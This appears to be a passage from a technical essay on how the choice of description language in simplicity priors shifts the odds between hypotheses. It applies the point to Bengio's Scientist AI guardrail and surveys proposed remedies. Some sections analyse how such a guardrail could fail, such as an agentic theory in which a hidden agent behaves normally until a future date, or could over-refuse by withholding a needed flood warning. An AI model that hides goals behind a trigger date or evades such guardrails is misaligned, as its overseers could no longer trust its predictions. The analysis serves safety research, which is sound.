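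The arithmetic is right, but the number of extra bits depends on the language. Suppose a plain theory and an agentic theory fit the data equally well. Releasing a certain answer will cause harm if the agentic theory is true, but not if the plain theory is true. Suppose also that a simplified guardrail withholds any answer with at least a 1 percent probability of causing harm.

| Extra length of the agentic theory | Its probability | Guardrail's decision |
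|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.0001% | Release |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | Release |
| 7 bits | 0.8% | Release |
| 6 bits | 1.5% | Withhold |
| 3 bits | 11% | Withhold |

The guardrail's decision changes when the agentic theory is about 6.6 bits longer than the plain one, which makes the odds 99 to 1 against it. In a language with a primitive for "planning agent", the agentic theory might be only 3 bits longer, and the guardrail would withhold an answer that it would release if the difference were 10 bits.

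Such a language need not be contrived. People make plans, so a good theory of the world probably has to describe planning. If the language allows definitions, the theory can define planning once and reuse it, just as a logical rule can reuse a definition of XOR. The agentic theory then needs extra bits only to specify the additional agent's location and goals. That could still take more than ten bits, but the paper gives no estimate for any particular language.

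Agentic theories could become even shorter if the language allows descriptions to cite theories already in the scientific literature, as Bengio describes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Citing one entry from an encyclopedia of a million takes about 20 bits, while spelling out a new theory might take 500. Bengio sees an advantage in this, because the system would be less likely to overlook a known theory. But people have also written a great deal about AI systems with hidden goals, so theories about such systems would get short descriptions too.

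A causal model's weight, like that of a theory with several wordings, also depends on how many programs express it. If the agentic model has 64 programs, each ten bits longer than the plain model's only program, together they weigh as much as a single program four bits longer than the plain model's. The agentic model's probability is then 5.9 percent, and the guardrail withholds the answer.

### The guardrail in the 2026 paper

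The proposed guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the Scaffold releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. It blocks the release if the increase reaches a chosen threshold, rather than if the probability of harm reaches a fixed level.

Suppose the harm has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the Scaffold withholds the answer. Releasing the answer leaves that probability unchanged under the plain theory but makes harm certain under the agentic theory. In a language where the two theories differ in length by 10 bits, release raises the log-odds of harm by about 1 bit. In a language where they differ by 3 bits, it raises them by about 7 bits. A threshold of 3 bits would therefore give different decisions in the two languages.

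The result is different for harms that are otherwise very rare. If the probability without release is one in a million, the increases are about 10 bits and 17 bits. The language still shifts the estimate by 7 bits, but a threshold of 3 bits blocks the release in both languages.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Giving more weight to agentic theories is not necessarily dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the posterior gives substantial weight to a theory involving a malicious agent, it will also give a high probability to the harm that agent would do, which makes the guardrail more cautious. They add that people could discover such a theory by asking the system to explain its data.

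A theory that falsely predicts safety is more worrying, but averaging limits its influence. Suppose a truthful theory gives an action a 10 percent chance of causing harm, and a deceptive theory gives it no chance. If the deceptive theory has a probability of 11 percent, the average chance of harm is still 8.9 percent. To bring the average below 1 percent, the deceptive theory needs a probability above 90 percent. If both theories fit the data equally well, the deceptive one would have to be more than 3.2 bits shorter than the truthful one. A language with a primitive for planning agents therefore seems more likely to cause unnecessary refusals than to hide a danger.

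*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues that agentic theories face a second penalty, because adding an agent to a theory is likely to make its predictions worse. This argument works if the agent's supposed behavior would show up in the data. But a theory in which the agent behaves normally until some future date fits the existing data as well as the same theory without the agent. Only its extra description length then counts against it, including the bits that specify the date.

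Part of the second penalty comes from limited computing power. Planning takes a lot of computation, so a network with fixed computing power will tend to work out an agentic theory's predictions badly and underestimate its likelihood. The exact posterior contains no such penalty. According to the paper, more computing power should bring the network closer to the exact posterior. This protection should therefore weaken as the system improves. The same penalty also counts against true theories that take a lot of computation. In the paper's example, the system would favor chemical approximations over quantum physics when making predictions about large molecules.

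### A real hazard with a long description

A language can also make a real danger seem unlikely by making it long to describe. Suppose a city wants to change the disinfectant in its drinking water. The new one is harmless in most places, but it dissolves lead from old pipes if the water is soft and warm. One theory is that the new disinfectant is safe everywhere, and another includes this exception. No city has used the disinfectant under those conditions, so both theories fit the data equally well.

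In a language with a short term for this kind of corrosion, the exception might add 5 bits to the hazardous theory. The theory then has a probability of 3 percent, and a guardrail with a 1 percent threshold blocks the change. If a description in the language has to spell out the chemistry, the exception might add 40 bits. The theory's probability is then about one in a trillion, and the guardrail allows the change. Raising the probability to 1 percent would take about 33 bits of evidence, so the city would need 17 tests if each relevant test supplied 2 bits.

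Bengio also proposes a rule that sounds stricter: reject an action if any plausible theory predicts serious harm. In practice, he would search for a single theory for which the joint probability of the theory and the harm exceeds a threshold. This would not help with the 40-bit exception, and it can be less cautious than averaging over theories. Suppose twenty theories each predict a different disaster, and each is ten bits longer than the theory that the action is safe. Each has a probability of just under 0.1 percent, but together they have a probability of 1.9 percent. With a 1 percent threshold, averaging would block the action, but the search for a single theory would not.

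A guardrail could use a much lower threshold, low enough that the true theory would probably stay above it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that if the true theory is among those under consideration, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, a true theory with a prior of 1 in 1,000 has at least a 95 percent chance of never falling below 1 in 20,000.

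A guardrail that checks every theory above a cutoff therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of including the true one, if the cutoff is below 5 percent of the true theory's prior. Each extra bit in the true theory's description halves the required cutoff. With a prior of 2^−40, the cutoff has to be below about 5 in 100 trillion. A cutoff that low would also admit a great many baseless theories, some of which would predict disaster from almost any untried action. The designers also can't calculate the right cutoff in advance, because they don't know which theory is true.

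The same paper also gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm, which holds with confidence 1 − δ. To compute it, each theory's posterior is multiplied by the probability of harm that theory predicts, and the largest product is divided by δ times the true theory's prior. If that prior is 2^−10 and δ is 5 percent, the bound is below 1 percent only if every product is below about one in two million. Here also, each extra bit in the true theory's description halves the threshold.

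### Which questions the data settle

For many questions, the data would make the choice of language unimportant. LawZero uses the example of whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Weather records cover many similar days, so theories that forecast poorly lose their weight. The bound on a Solomonoff predictor's total loss similarly limits how much the choice of language can matter over a long series of forecasts.

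A large dataset helps less with an action nobody has tried. A billion records about other disinfectants may contain no evidence about a reaction that occurs only with the new one. Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, so that the laws of nature do not change over time. This requirement does not seem to rule out theories like grue, so the prior still has to. A mechanism can take the date as an input, and "green before time t and blue afterward" then describes a single mechanism that never changes.

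Questions about cause and effect can also remain open. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that nobody can work out the correct causal model without either acting on the world or making causal assumptions. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before effects and that people's causal claims are usually right. These assumptions would settle many ordinary cases, but they would help less where people disagree about the cause or where two conditions develop together, as poor sleep and anxiety may. Bengio points out that several causal models can remain compatible with even unlimited observational data.

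Experiments could distinguish some of these models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system that would suggest experiments for people to carry out, favoring those with a high expected information gain. But the expected gain depends on the posterior, so the language also affects which experiments the system suggests. A decisive test of the lead hazard has an expected gain of about 0.2 bits if the hazardous theory is 5 bits longer than its rival. If the hazardous theory is 40 bits longer, the expected gain is about 4 × 10^−11 bits, and the system would almost never suggest the test.

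False alarms can also last. If the guardrail blocks every use of a harmless disinfectant, nobody collects the data that would show it is safe, as with the drug that doctors stop prescribing. To get that data, people would have to overrule the guardrail or run a small trial.

More data may also fail to settle questions about things nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions, or to decide between equivalent models, such as one that treats weight in kilograms as the cause and one that treats weight in pounds as the cause.

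### Checks on meaning, and abstention

Bengio and colleagues expect the data to constrain what the system's statements mean. If the system has learned the meaning of "this drug is safe" correctly, its probability for that statement should be consistent with its probabilities for paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims. A hidden, deviant meaning would usually conflict with some of these. They also argue that a deviant meaning needs a longer description, so it would have to explain the data better to compensate.

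These checks should catch many misunderstandings, and the paper suggests testing them with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. But suppose the system interprets "safe" as "safe until 2035". That could fit every paraphrase and measurement recorded so far. Only its description length would count against it, and the size of that penalty depends on the description language. So consistent answers to reworded questions do not show that another language would have led to the same answers.

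The system can also abstain when it is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues count it as a failure of caution if the Predictor is highly confident and the exact posterior is not. For example, the Predictor should not give a statement a probability above 99 percent if the posterior gives it less than 98 percent. But in the water example, the 40-bit language makes the posterior itself almost certain that the change is safe, so a Predictor that reports this meets the standard. Abstention therefore protects only against uncertainty within one prior and misses disagreement between priors based on different languages.

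Abstaining can also be harmful. The paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option and says that other cases need separate analysis. For example, if a language gives too much weight to a theory in which a flood warning causes a deadly panic, the guardrail could withhold a warning that people need.

### The prior over theories and the network's starting point

The main safety theorem in the 2026 paper also involves μ, a probability distribution that is easy to confuse with P₀. P₀ assigns probabilities to theories about the world. Training starts from a random Predictor network, and μ is the distribution of these starting networks. It depends on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights, and rewriting P₀ in another language would not change it.

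The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Among random Predictors with about the same training loss, some fraction are dangerous. The limit is the largest such fraction at any level of loss, multiplied by a factor for how much training could increase it. Bengio and colleagues argue that the fraction should be tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to miss 100 dangerous replies to each user. If 1 percent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. The example is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

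In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of predictors. This is a claim about networks, so it does not show that agentic theories have a low probability under P₀. The 2026 paper makes a separate, informal claim about P₀, that mechanisms capable of supporting a difficult harmful plan should occupy a small part of the space of causal models. The size of that part depends on the description language.

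The choice of language also affects the theorem because the paper uses Pₙ to measure how dangerous a Predictor is. Suppose P₀ gives almost no weight to the true theory of how the chatbot harms people, and the data do not correct this. The exact posterior Pₙ would then give harm a low enough probability for all 10,000 dangerous replies to be approved. These errors would all come from underestimating one theory, so they would not require an unlikely coincidence. A Predictor that matched Pₙ perfectly would have zero training loss and would not count as dangerous, because Pₙ itself gives the harm a low probability.

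The paper acknowledges this limitation and separately assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the added risk, as measured by that posterior, below an acceptable level. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the safety case as dependent on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. But in the 40-bit language, the posterior in the water example would meet this risk threshold because it gives the lead hazard a probability of one in a trillion. To find the error, someone would have to compare that estimate with evidence or expert judgment that does not depend on the same prior.

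## Ways to choose a language, or to average over several

Anyone who uses a simplicity prior has to write it in some language, and the remedies discussed so far only narrow the choice. Someone still has to decide whose words count for Goodman's entrenchment, which properties count as natural for Lewis, and which collection of formulas to learn a prior from. Researchers looking for more general solutions have suggested defining a natural machine, relying on background knowledge to make the choice unimportant, averaging over many languages, or simply agreeing on one.

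### Short compilers

Marcus Hutter suggested that any two natural machines have short interpreters for each other. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls this the short compiler assumption and derives a test from it, by which a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine.

The test excludes U_bad, the machine that prints a million random bits from a one-bit program, because an interpreter for U_bad must contain all million bits. The *Treatise* makes the same point with assembly language, the low-level code that a processor runs. If a language is designed so that the variable j stands for a long, complex string, "print j" is a short program in that language, but compiling it into assembly language produces a program that contains the whole string.

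The test needs a definition of "short", and the limit determines how much a designer can favor particular hypotheses. With a limit of 300 bits, nobody can build a million-bit string into a natural machine, but a designer can still build in almost any hypothesis that takes 250 bits. Many of the hypotheses people argue about are shorter than that. A much lower limit would exclude ordinary languages. For example, the interpreter that links C to Tromp's binary lambda calculus takes 5,200 bits.

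Leike and Hutter consider requiring short compilers to and from a reference machine, but object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their results suggest the requirement is also too weak. Their dogmatic machine, which can stop AIXI from ever trying anything new, runs ordinary programs with only 7 extra bits in the example given earlier. To emulate the dogmatic machine, an ordinary machine needs an interpreter for itself, a description of the policy AIXI must follow, and a few smaller items. If the policy is "do nothing", the total might be a few hundred bits in a compact language. A test lenient enough to admit C would probably admit the dogmatic machine too.

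Someone also has to choose the reference machine. The *Treatise* acknowledges that looking for the most natural one is circular, but says the exact choice has little practical effect. That is reasonable for measuring the information in a large file, but not for comparing two 200-bit hypotheses. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called formally identifying natural machines the most important open problem on his list, and probably the hardest.

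### Weighting machines by how easily others emulate them

Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He started from the fact that U_bad is much harder to emulate than the ordinary machine U_nice. If the same is true of unnatural machines in general, a machine that reads random bits should emulate natural machines much more often than unnatural ones.

To make this precise, Müller treats a computer that has read one bit of its program as a new computer, which handles the rest of the program as the old one would have. For example, U_bad becomes U_nice after reading a 1. If it reads a 0 instead, it can only print one fixed string, so it is no longer universal, and he excludes such machines. Random bits then produce a random walk among universal machines, which is a Markov process because each step depends only on the current machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine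 in the long run, those shares would form a stationary distribution and could serve as the machines' weights. A string's probability would then be the weighted average of its probabilities on all the machines.

Müller proves that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. His proof uses a sequence of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which Mᵢ reads the next i bits. If they are all zeros, Mᵢ becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the sequence is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, so a walk that starts at M₁ has a chance of 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 percent, of never leaving, and at least that chance of never returning to M₁. Since the walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine, its long-run share of time at each machine is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces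 slightly modified copies of itself.

Leaving out some machines can produce a set that has a stationary distribution, although Müller knows of no interesting example. The resulting weights would remove some arbitrary preferences. For example, if every machine in the set has a counterpart that swaps the 0s and 1s in its output, then 10111 and 01000 get equal weight.

But there is no unique set of machines to choose. If we take a set that works and apply the same computable reshuffling of strings to every machine's output, the new machines emulate one another exactly as the old ones did. They therefore also have a stationary distribution, but it gives the old weights to different strings. Müller interprets the reshuffling as renaming the things the strings describe. For example, a physicist can encode the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and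 the two encodings can give the same state different complexities.

He concludes that every attempt to define complexity independently of the machine must fail, which is somewhat more than he proves. Renaming rules out methods based only on how machines emulate one another, because it leaves that pattern unchanged, but it doesn't rule out methods that use facts about what the strings stand for. As with "green" and "grue", a reason to prefer one description has to come from outside the syntax.

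### Starting from what people already know

People who make predictions usually know a great deal already. The *Treatise* describes two ways to include this background knowledge. One is to put it at the start of the data that the predictor continues. The other is to give it to the machine as an extra input and measure each hypothesis by the length of its shortest program given that input. The *Treatise* argues that the choice of machine would hardly affect predictions if the data began with all of science.

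For many everyday predictions this is probably right. But background data cannot change the odds between hypotheses that fit those data equally well. In the drinking-water example, the theory that a new disinfectant dissolves lead under certain conditions was 5 bits longer than its rival in one language and 40 bits longer in another. Both theories fit everything known equally well, so the 35-bit difference between the languages remains even if all of science is put at the start of the data.

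Supplying the knowledge as an input can reduce the shift, because a description can then refer to the relevant chemistry instead of spelling it out. However, an input can shorten false theories as well as true ones. Suppose that a true theory and a false theory each take 500 bits, and the input contains only the false one. If referring to the false theory then takes 20 bits, the odds move against the true theory by 480 bits. The *Treatise* expects an extra input never to slow learning, because a program can always ignore it. That holds for the bound on total error, which depends only on the length of the true theory, but the odds can still move toward a false theory.

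The *Treatise* calls the two methods nearly equivalent in theory, but Ebtekar and colleagues describe a case in which they differ greatly. Suppose the background knowledge is a long run of zeros. If the zeros come at the start of the data, the probability that the next bit is a 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If the zeros are only an input, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because a program that ignores the input and prints a 1 has the same length however long the run is. Treating knowledge as an input therefore keeps more alternatives plausible, and it allows a separate bound on the loss in each new task. These separate bounds add up over many tasks, so a predictor that treats its whole past as data has a better bound on total loss.

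### Averaging over languages

We can also use several languages at once. Give language i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and write Lᵢ(h) for the length of hypothesis h in that language. The mixture gives h a prior weight of

w₁ × 2^−L₁(h) + w₂ × 2^−L₂(h) + …

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the hypothesis is at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits longer in the mixture than in language i. The extra length is at most 2 bits with four equally weighted languages and about 10 bits with a thousand.

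Mixing works very well for prediction, because the same limit applies to the total log-loss. Someone who mixes four languages loses at most 2 bits more, over the whole future, than someone who happened to pick the best one, while picking a poor one could add hundreds of bits to the loss.

Mixing also moderates extreme odds. In the example of flat and curved space, one language favored curved space by a million to 1, another gave even odds, and a third favored flat space by a million to 1. With equal weights for the languages, the mixture gives even odds. With weights of 90, 5 and 5 percent, it favors curved space by 18 to 1. Each theory gets nearly all its prior probability from the language in which it is shortest, so the odds are close to the ratio of those two languages' weights. No measurement will settle which language or which weights to use, but switching from the first language to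 the third shifts the odds by about 40 bits, while switching between these two sets of weights shifts them by only about 4.

The drawback is that adding a language to a mixture raises the probability of whatever that language makes short. Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 20 bits in English and "all emeralds are grue" takes 50, so the odds against grue are about a billion to 1. If we add a language in which grue takes 20 bits and give it a weight of only one in a thousand, grue takes about 30 bits in the mixture, and the odds against it fall to about 1,000 to 1. To keep grue improbable, we have to give such languages tiny weights, which requires a reason to distrust them.

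Infinitely many languages cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. One could give less weight to languages with longer descriptions, but that is a simplicity prior over languages, and it requires choosing a language in which to describe them.

Young studied this kind of average in August 2026 under the name hierarchical Solomonoff induction, which uses a *hyperprior* to assign a weight to every universal machine. Young proves that the priors obtained this way are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors, so any prior produced by averaging over machines can also be produced by a single machine.

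One half of the proof adds up what each machine contributes to each hypothesis. If a machine has a weight of 1/2 and gives a hypothesis a weight of 1/4, it contributes 1/8 to that hypothesis. The totals form one list of weights over hypotheses, and some universal machine has that list. For the other half, Young starts with any Solomonoff prior and puts nearly all of the hyperprior's weight on a slightly adjusted copy of it. The remaining weight goes to all the other machines, and the adjustment exactly cancels their influence. Averaging over every universal machine therefore does not make a prior neutral, since even a prior that strongly expects emeralds to turn blue is such an average.

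The hyperprior offers a way to learn the language from experience. Young multiplies each machine's weight by the probability it gave to each sequence in a collection, so machines that predict the data well count for more. The total extra loss over predicting from the true source is at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the hyperprior weight of the machine that matches the source. If w is one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per sequence over 1,000 sequences.

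Learning the language still requires a starting bias. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by treating a series of learning problems as one large problem. Every possible next problem is consistent with those already solved, however many there are. If all continuations of the series start out equally probable, past success gives no information about the next problem. Young accepts that the method depends on the hyperprior, just as Solomonoff's depends on the choice of machine.

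### Agreeing on one small machine

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed separating the part of a language that people can agree on from the part that differs from person to person. Everyone would use the same minimal universal machine. They describe this machine as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Each person would then give the machine a read-only tape of everything they have access to, including interpreters for other languages.

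A description can now refer to the tape instead of repeating what is on it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with *Hamlet*. One can specify the play by its full text, a compressed file, a short command that downloads it, or, for a reader who knows where to find a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet". Similarly, if the tape begins with interpreters for three languages, a program only has to specify which one it uses. The paper's code for numbers uses one bit for 1 and three bits each for 2 and 3, so the languages take 1, 3 and 3 bits to select, plus a small shared constant. One language has to come first, but its 2-bit advantage, a factor of 4 in prior weight, is negligible compared with the thousands of bits that an interpreter can take.

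Ebtekar and colleagues defend this prior on the grounds that it favors *accessible* predictors, meaning ones that someone with that tape could find with a short program, rather than on the grounds that the world is simple. They prove that a rival predictor can beat this one by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but missing from the tape, plus a small constant, and that a short program cannot be expected to create much of this information. Anyone who objects that another language would predict better can therefore put that language on the tape.

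I find this the most convincing of the general remedies as an account of prediction.

Its guarantee covers log-loss, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that it fails if we count mistakes instead. On a sequence built to defeat the predictor, as in Putnam's argument, every guess is wrong, even though always guessing the more common of the two symbols would be right at least half the time.

The guarantee also does not fix the odds between two particular hypotheses, which depend on what is on the tape and where. The description of the lead hazard is short if the relevant chemistry is near the beginning of the tape, and long otherwise. Adding more material to the tape does not always help. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's library of every possible 410-page book, in which the directions to a book are as long as the book itself. A tape that listed every possible language would have the same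 problem, because selecting a language would take about as many bits as writing an interpreter for it.

### Human nature, and families of hypotheses

The philosopher Alexander Pruss suggested in February 2026 that human nature could fix the language. On such a view, people are right to prefer "green" to "grue" because of the kind of creature they are, and creatures with a different nature could be right to prefer "grue". The view doesn't require a language that suits every possible mind. Experiments on how people learn rules might help identify the language that human nature fixes, although Endress's examples suggest that people use different languages for shapes and speech.

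The language natural to human minds may not lead to accurate beliefs. Human minds developed among medium-sized objects, and it would take a further argument to show that their language also suits quarks or galaxies. If human nature sets the standard for reasonable belief whether or not it leads to the truth, that settles which language to use, but it is of little help to someone deciding how to bet.

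Hierarchical Bayesian reasoning favors simple hypotheses without measuring program length. It does this by dividing the prior probability among families of hypotheses and then among the members of each family, which gives each member of a small family a larger share.

An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows how much depends on the families. The task is to learn a function on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. The inputs 4, 8 and 11 gave the outputs 4, 8 and 11. The function x fits these data and predicts 0 for the input 0. The function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits but predicts 9.

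There are 361 straight-line functions in this arithmetic and 130,321 functions of degree three or less. If each of these two families gets half the probability, divided equally among its members, the odds are 362 to 1 in favor of x. But there are also 361 functions that begin with x³ − 4x², and if this family replaces the straight lines, the odds are 362 to 1 in favor of the cubic. Changing the family shifts the log-odds by 17 bits, and the three observations don't reduce the shift. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the two cases are formally symmetric once we set aside our intuitive preference for straight lines, even though the cubic family looks contrived.

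### Norton and Sterkenburg on what justifies simplicity

Philosophers disagree about what could justify a preference for simplicity. John Norton holds that simplicity is a good guide only when background facts fit the language. For example, the Moon and the Sun pull on the sea in regular cycles, so a short sum of sine waves describes the tides well and predicts them years ahead. A short polynomial might fit a day's measurements equally well, but it would eventually predict that the sea will rise or fall without limit. Facts about the Moon and the Sun justify trusting short formulas written as sums of sine waves.

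This makes the choice of language partly an empirical question, which seems right for tides and for most of symbolic regression. But people learned the background facts by induction too, so the justification depends on earlier inferences. Norton's view also gives the least guidance when people know few relevant facts, and that is when the prior has the most influence.

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) defends a more general preference for simplicity, building on an argument published in 2025. The means-ends argument is that anyone who wants certain guarantees about their predictions has to prefer simplicity in a certain sense. It does not assume that the truth is simple.

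Sterkenburg's example is a program that learns to recognize seabass in underwater photographs from two features, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness of the picture. Each photograph is a point on a graph, and a rule divides the graph into "seabass" and "not seabass". If the program considers only straight-line rules, and has enough photographs to train on, every such rule's error rate on those photographs will probably be close to its true error rate. The user can therefore trust a low error rate, and can tell from a high one that straight lines are not good enough.

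This guarantee requires the whole class of rules to have limited capacity. Straight lines can divide three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but they cannot divide any set of four points in all sixteen. Polynomial curves of unlimited degree can divide any number of points in every way, so a perfect score on the training set is no evidence that such a curve is a good rule. The 2026 paper extends the argument to regularization, in which a learner accepts a somewhat worse fit in exchange for a simpler class.

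Capacity has an advantage over description length, because rewriting the rules in another notation does not change how a class can divide the points. But many classes have low capacity, and the argument does not favor one of them over the others. The straight lines and the contrived cubics in the previous example, for instance, are equally small families. Sterkenburg acknowledges that such guarantees are relative to the chosen model, but argues that they still support a real norm of simplicity. The guarantees also assume that new cases come at random from the same source as the training cases. That assumption fails for an untested disinfectant, and for emeralds after time t if the grue hypothesis is true.

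The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Norton explains why a short formula in a particular language can deserve trust, and Sterkenburg explains why a learner should limit its flexibility even without knowing whether the truth is simple. Sterkenburg also accepts the general view that statistical methods of this kind will not explain why scientists should prefer Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's. Neither argument justifies trusting a 20-bit difference between two hypotheses that comes only from the choice of language.

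### Recomputing the result in several languages

Since none of these remedies selects a single language, the practical course is to check whether the conclusion depends on the choice. An analyst can pick several languages that a competent person might have used, write each hypothesis as briefly as possible in each language, recompute the odds, and report the lowest and highest. If the conclusion changes from one language to another, the analyst should treat it as unsettled.

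The two MOND formulas for the motion of stars and gas in galaxies are an example. The study's own operators favored the exponential formula, but adding two kinds of mean to them favored the "simple" one. The last two columns show what would happen if future data favored the exponential formula by 5 or 20 bits.

| Language | Prior odds | After 5 bits of data | After 20 bits of data |
|---|---|---|---|
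| The study's operators | 72 to 1 for exponential | 2,300 to 1 for exponential | 75 million to 1 for exponential |
| Two kinds of mean added | 21 to 1 for simple | 1.5 to 1 for exponential | 50,000 to 1 for exponential |

Before any new data, the choice between the formulas is unsettled. After 5 bits both languages favor the exponential formula, but someone who needs odds of 100 to 1 would need more data. After 20 bits the choice between these two languages no longer matters for most purposes.

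If averaging the two languages with equal weights gives moderate odds, a reader cannot tell whether both languages gave moderate odds or each gave extreme odds in opposite directions. Reporting the range of odds across the two languages shows which is the case.

The hard part is deciding which languages to include. If they differ only in trivial ways, the range will be too narrow, so it is better to vary features that have caused large shifts elsewhere, such as the primitives, how much constants add to a description's length, the collection of formulas used to set the weights, and whether a description can define new terms. But if the list includes a language built around one hypothesis, almost every conclusion will look unsettled. A reasonable safeguard is to fix the list before calculating any odds and to admit only languages that have some use apart from the dispute. The choice is still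 a matter of judgment, but people who disagree about it can at least see which language accounts for their disagreement.

It also helps to report how large a change in description lengths would reverse the conclusion. A lead of 10 bits is fragile, because defining XOR in a language that lacks it can add 45 bits to a description. A lead of 10,000 bits would survive any ordinary change of programming language, though not a switch to a language built to reverse it.

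People sometimes have to make a decision while different languages still give different probabilities. In the drinking-water example, the probability that the new disinfectant is hazardous was 3 percent in one language and about one in a trillion in the other. A city that saw only the second figure would probably go ahead, but the first figure is a good reason to test the disinfectant on some old lead pipes first.
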